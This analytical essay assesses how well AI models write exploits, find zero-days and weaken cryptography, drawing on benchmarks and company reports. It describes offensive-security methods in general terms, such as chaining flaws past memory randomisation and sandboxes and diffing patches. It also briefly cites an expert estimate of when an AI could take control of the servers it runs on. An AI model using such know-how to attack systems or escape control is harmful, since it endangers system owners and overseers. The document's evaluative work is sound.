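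Dean also expected the Chinese developers to be about six months behind the American ones. Lyptus found that GLM-5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, was about level with the most capable models from four months earlier. These results fit the prediction, although Dean was predicting the gap between the companies' best internal models, which outsiders can't test.

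In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman at cybersecurity in 2027. Even if every prediction for December 2026 is right, the best AI now does the work of three top hackers on a day-long task, but less than the work of one on a task that takes 200 hours.

### How the wording of a question decides the answer

Dean also asked security professionals at workshops how long the hacking tasks an AI can do would have to be before it could take control of the servers it runs on. The ten participants' combined answer was 271 days. It's unclear from the published wording whether a day means 8 hours of work or 24, so the answer could be about 2,200 hours or 6,500. Dean used roughly 3,000. The choice hardly affects the scenario's timeline, because by then the horizon is doubling about every two weeks, and an AI would reach the higher figure only about three weeks after the lower one. At Lyptus' rate of 5.7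 months per doubling, the gap would be nine months.

The wording of a forecasting question can change its answer from yes to no. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Suppose a forecasting site had then asked, "Will another company release a model with similar cyber capabilities before 7 October 2026?"

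By the end of April, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of contest-style tasks. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few runs, a difference of one is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this attack.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much stronger, and is about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. If the question meant that version, GPT-5.5 probably didn't count as similar, although the confidence intervals overlap. If "cyber capabilities" meant finding unknown flaws, nobody could have settled the question from benchmarks, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill.

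The word "release" is also ambiguous. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so it isn't clear whether a rival's model would have to be public or just available to a few customers.

A better question would name the version, the test, the budget and the judge. One example is "Before 7 October 2026, will AISI report that another company's model has completed its Cooling Tower network in at least three of ten attempts, with no more than 100 million tokens per attempt?" The stronger version of Mythos Preview completed that network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 never did. Forecasters who gave different probabilities would still be predicting the same event. But a yes would show only that another company's model had matched Mythos Preview on one simulated network, and most people would want to know much more than that.

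## Judging how well AI turns known flaws into working exploits

Most security benchmarks measure exploit writing, and the newest record how far a model gets as well as whether it succeeds. They are much more detailed than a contest rank or a time horizon, but they don't test people.

### From a crash to control

A flaw that crashes a program often lets stray data overwrite part of the computer's memory. An attacker can cause a crash just by overwriting something important, but to take control, they have to choose exactly what to overwrite and what to put there. Modern systems make both difficult. They shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts, so the attacker first has to find out where things are. They also run risky code in a sandbox, an isolated area with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over the code behind one web page can't reach the rest of the computer.

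One flaw often isn't enough to get past all these protections, so attackers combine several, and every step has to work. An exploit with four steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

A test at Anthropic suggests how much harder it is to take control of a program than to crash it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst result of each run on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control. Claude Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels but took complete control of only ten targets. Anthropic's earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also caused many crashes, but each got past the second level only once. The models had to find the flaws as well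 as exploit them, and many of the crashes may have been impossible to turn into anything more serious.

The same team compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more directly, using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

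These numbers count successful attempts, not different flaws, so a model could score just as high by exploiting the same few flaws repeatedly. The exploits worked against a stand-alone version of the engine, without the browser's outer protections. The experiment is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

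### Two benchmarks for exploit writing

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns, each with some thinking and one action, to get as far as it can toward a working exploit with V8's normal protections switched on.

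Software checks the result, and no human or AI judge is involved. It awards credit for 16 separate capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. To earn credit for the higher ones, an exploit has to work three times in a row with different memory layouts. This is how many of the 41 flaws three of the models took to each tier, counting the best of three tries:

| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
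|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control some memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Get at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 if it counted crashes, and by 18 to 0 if it counted only full control. The second score would not have shown that GPT-5.5 got partway to a working exploit on about a third of the flaws.

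The scaffold mattered much less than the model. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 gained full control through one flaw at about a fifth of the cost per run. Extra prompts to keep going or wrap up helped some models and hurt others. Combining the results from both sets of prompts raised Mythos Preview's total from 18 to 21, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

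The other benchmark, *ExploitGym*, is broader, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls what other programs can do). For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and has to extend that input into an exploit that reads a secret string. In the standard version, the model has two hours and some of the main protections are off. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the intended flaw.

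Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks, including those where it got in through a different flaw. Any of the 226 would satisfy an attacker, but 157 is the better measure of how well the model can exploit a particular flaw.

Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore 44% on ExploitBench and 17% on ExploitGym, even though ExploitGym had weaker protections. One reason for the gap is that ExploitBench allowed three tries. Another is that ExploitBench used only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect can lead to full control, while ExploitGym did not select for this. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its flaws can give an attacker control under the standard settings. If the true figure is 65%, a perfect exploit writer would solve about 584 tasks, and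 Mythos Preview solved 27% of that number.

### What a perfect score shows

Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly. When Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026, no publicly available model could gain full control in the main test. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026).

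Full control is the last of the 16 capabilities, so Astra's perfect score means that it gained full control through all 41 flaws. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, which suggests that few people can write such exploits.

But the flaws are public, and so are accounts of how people exploited some of them. OpenAI worried that Astra had learned from these accounts in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this version, which is the figure noze reported.

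Chance can't explain a drop that large. If the 41 old flaws were a random sample of all V8 flaws, a model that exploited all of them could very probably exploit at least 93% of the rest (0.93^41 is about 5%). The 39% is imprecise because it comes from only 20 new flaws, but the true rate is unlikely to be much above 60%.

Some of the drop could come from how tries were counted. Lee and Brumley's main results use the best of three tries. If Astra had an independent 39% chance on each try at each new flaw, its best-of-three score would be about 77% (1 − 0.61^3), which is much closer to 100% but still well short of it.

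Models may also succeed by remembering published exploits. ExploitBench changes the memory layout so that an exploit copied word for word fails, which led it to reject 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. A model could still remember the general plan of a published exploit and rebuild it. Lee and Brumley saw models recall techniques, much as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

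The new flaws may also be harder, or even impossible, to exploit fully. OpenAI chose them because they were recent and severe, whereas there was good evidence that the original 41 allowed full control. If only half of the new flaws allow full control, 39% would be close to the maximum. First-rate experts could test this by spending a few weeks on the same 20 flaws, which would also supply the missing human baseline.

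The 100% score shows that Astra can do the whole job, from a patch to full control, on every flaw in a difficult set. It doesn't show that Astra can do this for every V8 flaw. It also can't show that Astra is better than people, because the test consists largely of problems that people have solved or expect to be solvable. And a better model couldn't score any higher. In the second test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit, which is more impressive than either percentage because it can't have remembered them.

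AI systems can still improve on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security that OpenAI released in November, scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). If OpenAI used the standard settings and about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, GPT-6 Cyber exploited roughly three-quarters of the exploitable ones.

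The results are weaker on real systems. Irregular gave Astra challenges that involved reaching a security goal on real software and hardware, some using a new flaw and others a known one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Exploits from new patches

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed and attack machines that haven't been updated yet. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this.

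The Firefox test used 18 patches to the browser's JavaScript engine. The models got the code changes, the name of the affected component and the severity rating, but no internet access. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the patched flaws and turned eight into exploits that ran its own code, while Opus 4.8 produced two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours.

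The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program and an automatic reconstruction of its code. Mythos Preview crashed the system using 18 of the flaws. With eight, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, which no other model managed. The slowest of these eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

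These times are slightly low because the researchers counted the fastest of three tries for each flaw. They also ran the Firefox exploits on the engine alone, as in the earlier comparison. But even if the exploits took several times longer to build, they would be ready well before most people were safe. The Firefox patches appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days just to offer a Windows patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

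Xiao and colleagues cite past attacks for comparison with people. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. These figures measure the days before an exploit existed, not the hours spent working on it, and an attacker may have started late or had no reason to hurry. They therefore aren't a human baseline, and nobody timed experts on the same 39 patches.

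Another indirect comparison uses Microsoft's ratings, which classed 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change. That's plausible, but Microsoft is predicting both whether attackers could exploit a flaw and whether they would try. Mythos Preview also didn't gain full control through any of the other 13 flaws.

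### Nearly a thousand Linux exploits

In November 2026, headlines reported that an OpenAI system had exploited 948 of 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated process in which some AI agents searched the kernel for flaws and others confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. Nobody gave the system a list of 1,724 flaws, so 948 of 1,724, or 55%, is not a benchmark score.

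The 948 flaws allow local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run programs on a machine as an ordinary user becomes its administrator. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system gained administrator access through each of them in testing and used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

The 55% means very little because the system chose which flaws to report. Reporting only the most promising flaws would raise the percentage, and including trivial ones would lower it, even if the system produced the same exploits. The other 776 flaws may be impossible to exploit, or the system may have failed to find a way to exploit them.

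The count of 948 is much more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same scaffold, so GPT-6 Cyber exploited almost six times as many, although some of that lead probably comes from finding more flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost of the whole run at $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. At the $49 an hour that Alias Robotics assumed for a security professional, $1,280 would buy about 26 hours of work, and a kernel specialist probably charges a lot more. In that time the person would have to find a new flaw in one of the world's most closely studied programs and write an exploit for it. Some people could do this occasionally, but it's hard to believe that any team could do it 948 times at that price.

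All of these figures come from OpenAI, though the kernel's maintainers have to examine each flaw before they accept a patch.

### Epoch AI's answer to the sceptics

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people suspected the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many security tests, and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined these objections in a June 2026 review, where it also placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of some fifteen benchmarks.

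It found two reasons why the models had looked so similar. First, some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5, as the sceptics who cited those results had said. Second, many of the tests were nearly saturated. The gap was easy to see on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which had just appeared.

Epoch AI also tried to correct for tests on which 100% is impossible. It treated 65% as full marks on ExploitGym and found that any figure of 50% or more led to much the same conclusion. It judged that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits but was much less sure about finding flaws, where earlier models were already good and the companies involved had suddenly started spending far more on the search.

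The review convincingly answers the claim that Mythos Preview was mostly hype. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release was not strong evidence for it, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on safeguards, how quickly defenders react and what criminals choose to do, as well as on the model's skill.

But one weakness of the review is that its result depends partly on Anthropic, the company whose claim was in question. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests, and Anthropic ran the model on three of them. There's no particular reason to distrust the result, though, because ExploitBench's developers checked the records of their test and the UK AI Security Institute ran the fourth set independently. The index also ranks AI models only against one another, so it can't show whether any of them is better than people.

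### AI and the best exploit writers

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these tests had people do the same tasks under stated conditions, so there is no human average to put into the formula for a lead. The closest thing to a direct comparison is one case from ExploitBench, involving a V8 flaw for which people had published exploits that worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, an experienced exploit writer and one of the benchmark's developers, had discussed a more reliable approach with someone who had written one of those exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach, and its exploit worked almost every time.

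That is the best evidence that an AI system has outdone leading experts at writing exploits. But it's only one flaw out of 41, and the experts decided not to try to exploit it, so we don't know whether they would have failed. Even with the results from both sets of prompts combined, Mythos Preview failed to gain full control through 20 of the 41 flaws, and people may well have exploited some of those.

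AI's lead is much clearer in speed and volume. Eight Windows exploits in under six hours and 948 Linux exploits in one project are probably beyond any human team. A defender with hundreds of flaws to fix therefore can't assume that attackers will have time to exploit only a few. But producing many exploits quickly doesn't make a system better than the best person at the most difficult exploit.

Costs per success are also low and fairly consistent. Mythos Preview's main ExploitBench runs cost about $204 each. It made three tries at each of 41 flaws, for a total of roughly $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 it fully exploited. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Google's $10,000 reward is several times higher, but only the first expert to succeed gets it, so the average expert may earn much less for the same work.

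The lead over earlier models holds for browsers, operating systems, ordinary programs and smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave models eight tries at each of 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, and only Mythos Preview robbed all 12 in simulation. Since thieves had already robbed them all, a perfect score can only match people. Most of the other tests involve memory-handling flaws, and in many of them gaining control of one component counts as success. A complete attack on a browser must also escape that component. OpenAI reports that Astra has done this, using flaws it found itself.

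Reliability varies a lot. Mythos Preview succeeded in two of three tries on the typical V8 flaw it exploited. When Xiao and colleagues gave it 50 tries at triggering each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for one. Failed tries on a private copy cost only money, but the finished exploit may have to work the first time. ExploitBench requires an exploit to work repeatedly, but only on one exact version of V8. Lee and Brumley say they didn't test whether exploits would work on a slightly different version or evade security software, both of which are part of what a professional exploit writer sells.

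Mozilla has responded by issuing small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month, which leaves less time to use an exploit but doesn't make one harder to write. Stronger protections could make exploits harder to write, but according to *ExploitGym*, models still succeed on some of the flaws when common protections are switched on. However, the models could have read about those protections in training. Strong Go programs lost to an opponent trained specifically against them, and the equivalent test for an AI exploit writer would be a protection designed to defeat it.

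## Judging how well AI finds and fixes flaws nobody knew about

In most exploit-writing tests, somebody has already found the flaw, so a model may remember it from its training data. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by turning to zero-days, which are flaws nobody knew about, once Claude Mythos Preview was scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's older tests. A program's maintainers can also confirm that a new flaw is real.

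But discoveries are hard to score. A model that exploits 18 of a benchmark's 41 flaws has missed 23, but if it finds 18 new flaws in a web browser, nobody knows how many it missed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* adds that such results depend on which program the testers choose, when they look, how they set up the model, and luck. Once a flaw is public, it can't serve as a fresh test for the next model.

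There is a rough way to estimate how many flaws remain, which ecologists also use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same program separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, the total is

(40 × 30)/12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 flaws, so about 42 remain. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Lists from two AI models with similar training would probably overlap even more.

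### Two results from 2025

Many companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws in their products. In June 2025 an AI agent from the security start-up XBOW ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site that runs bounty programmes. XBOW said it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. At that point companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted roughly 300 more reports, while over 400 were duplicates or described nothing that needed fixing.

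XBOW's HackerOne ranking is one of the few comparisons between AI and people on real systems. However, the ranking rewards volume, so someone who spends three months on one brilliant discovery can rank below an agent that reports hundreds of ordinary flaws. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before sending them. The result is impressive because it shows that an AI company could out-produce the individual hackers on the site, but it doesn't show that the company's agent could find flaws they couldn't.

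DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested repair as well. Seven teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws to score the systems. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, and each task involved examining code that might contain no flaw.

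These totals combine seven systems, so each one alone did worse. No human teams worked on the same code, so the contest provides no human baseline. But it showed that by 2025 AI systems could do the whole job, from finding flaws to patching them, for less than most consultants would accept.

### What Project Glasswing found

In Anthropic's search for zero-days, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

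The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and these runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

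Another flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, which makes it less serious.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software. It showed these totals on 2 November:

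| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Maintainers received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without outside review. The dashboard also leaves out most of what Anthropic's partners found in their own products, which Anthropic put at more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May.

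The severity ratings have proved less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside reviewers had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and they agreed that 62% were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, who know best how people use their software. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

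Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's detailed record listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), and that its totals didn't match the dashboard's. Eighteen flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. A withdrawn finding isn't always false, because Anthropic also withdraws findings that repeat a known issue. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals were lower than October's because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

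In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since attackers could exploit unfixed flaws. Instead, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each report. Once the report is released, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic had already written the report when it published the fingerprint and hasn't changed it since. The fingerprint can't prove that the flaw is real or serious, so readers still have to trust Anthropic and the firms it hired for most of the findings.

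### Flaws that people missed for decades

A common argument is that Mythos Preview is better than the experts because it found the OpenBSD flaw, which they had missed for 27 years.

Finding a flaw that everyone else missed for decades doesn't prove superhuman skill, because people have done it too. In 2014 Stéphane Chazelas, a software developer, discovered the Shellshock flaw, which had gone unnoticed for about 25 years in Bash, a program on most Linux computers. Nobody concluded that he was better at security than everyone else alive. Somebody has to be the first to find each old flaw, and the finder may have been lucky or looked where others hadn't.

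A flaw's age also doesn't show how closely anyone looked for it. Anthropic chose its examples from thousands of findings and naturally mentioned the oldest. FFmpeg is a better case because researchers have written papers about how to test software like it. But much of that testing consisted of feeding the program millions of random files and waiting for a crash. So the FFmpeg flaw is good evidence that the model found something automated tools couldn't, but weaker evidence that it can outdo a person who reads the code carefully.

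The scale of the search could also explain much of the success. If a single run had only a 0.1% chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000). At $49 an hour, the $20,000 would pay a professional to work on OpenBSD full-time for about ten weeks, but nobody has tried that for comparison.

Searching at scale is arguably a superhuman ability in itself, since no employer can hire a thousand patient experts for an afternoon. That scale makes these systems useful, but searching more at a lower price doesn't show whether AI can find flaws that the best people would miss if they looked.

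Epoch AI pointed to a related explanation, a sudden rise in spending. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above in May. Mythos Preview had just become available, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI also notes that published flaws are a poor measure of discoveries, because the count omits those not yet disclosed.

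The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a small model flags 90% of faulty functions (short sections of a program) but also 10% of sound ones. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, it would raise 1,008 alarms, only nine of them real. This model would look excellent when shown the right function but be almost useless for searching the whole program. A better test would give the small models all the code and count their false alarms.

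The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a data transfer tool that is among the most closely audited programs in the world. Mythos Preview produced five findings, and the maintainers accepted only one as a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model was finding more advanced flaws than the AI tools that had previously checked the code.

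This shows that earlier tools were good, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of Mythos Preview. If those tools had removed nearly all of curl's flaws, even a perfect searcher would find almost nothing. Schneier goes too far in saying it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so this doesn't prove that Mythos Preview is better. Epoch AI seems about right in concluding that the model's clearest advantages over its predecessors are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at picking out the flaws that matter.

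Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new type of flaw. Mozilla has dealt with many such researchers, so its opinion is worth something, but it rated the model only as their equal and did not base that rating on a trial.

### The same real targets for every model

Irregular built FrontierCyber to keep the advantages of real discoveries while making results comparable across models. Each challenge uses a real system, such as a phone, a database or a web browser, and sets a goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody plants a flaw or suggests where to look. Every model starts from the same position with the same tools, and software confirms success when the model retrieves a hidden string.

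GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These are Irregular's success rates by level of difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular has to predict a challenge's difficulty before anyone has solved it, using clues such as how complex the system is and how closely experts have already studied it. Either some predictions were wrong, or what makes a target hard for people is less of an obstacle for AI.

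The zeros at the Elite level are also hard to interpret, because nobody planted a flaw and so nobody knows whether a solution exists. An Elite challenge might be solvable by the best human team or by no one. Paying leading experts to attempt the same challenges would be the way to find out, but Irregular's results include no human scores.

FrontierCyber helps show whether newer models find flaws that older ones can't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws Sol discovered. But Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed on the same targets, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. So at least part of the recent rise in discoveries comes from better models rather than bigger budgets.

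OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber reported 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, a program that thousands of skilled people work on. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $700 per reported flaw.

### Fixing what AI finds

Finding a flaw makes users no safer unless someone fixes it, and they may be less safe if an attacker finds it too. Finding has become much faster than fixing. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's totals for 22 May, which were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 and 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and about three a day were fixed. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

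The true backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports are wrong or describe things that don't need fixing. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many of them are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Such a report takes almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong.

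How often AI reports are wrong depends on the type of flaw. Many memory errors are easy to confirm because a checking tool detects them automatically when the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of such errors from Opus 4.6, and all of the errors were real. It is harder to check automatically whether a program has given a user too much access, because that depends on what its makers intended. Even so, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and considered its rate of false reports better than that of human testers.

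High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. Much of that delay comes from people having to understand the report, choose a solution and test it, so the slow pace doesn't show that AI is bad at writing fixes. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this purpose, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

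That figure doesn't measure how many of the patches were good, and a mistake in a patch may go unnoticed for months. Astra's success rate on CWE-bench is 64%, so a company that accepted its patches without checking them would soon end up with bad ones. Nobody has measured how often experienced maintainers succeed on the same tasks, so there is no basis for calling AI superhuman at repair. Testers could compare the two by mixing AI and human patches, hiding who wrote each one, and having specialists try to break them.

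### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Programmers often make mistakes when they turn an algorithm into code, and AI finds many of them. A weakness in the algorithm itself is rarer and more serious, because it affects every program that uses the algorithm correctly. Finding one is also a better test of skill, because specialists build careers on breaking well-known algorithms and publish their best attempts.

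Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results by Mythos Preview. One is a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that the US standards agency NIST was considering because it should resist future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics after about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

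The other result concerned AES, the world's most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin it has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still not a practical threat because it requires 2^105 chosen messages, which is impossible to obtain.

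People gave the model little technical help. The person who supervised the HAWK work wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project. In the AES work, the main obstacle was that the model treated progress as impossible and kept looking for something easier. A researcher repeatedly told it to aim for a publishable discovery. Finding the AES attack took a week, and checking it then took two researchers nearly a month. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that HAWK was easier to check because the attack on the weaker version finishes in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

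Both results are high-quality research, and it is much harder to argue that nobody had looked for these flaws than for one in an obscure line of OpenBSD. But people also break algorithms that have passed years of review. Anthropic mentions SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant methods, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. That attack was far more damaging than the one on HAWK.

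More results followed in the autumn on RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number. Factoring records depend heavily on computing power, so this one is weaker evidence of insight than the HAWK attack.

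In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computing cost of forging signatures and factoring keys for 1024-bit RSA, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of that size are outdated, and those of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The gain was also moderate. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives a 3.5-fold reduction in computing cost and four billion queries for a single forgery, which would take about 46 days at a thousand queries a second. Because cryptographers worked with the agents, the result is evidence of what people and AI can do together, not of what AI can do alone.

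The most important announcement gives the fewest details. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they have existed for as long as the methods themselves. They don't affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

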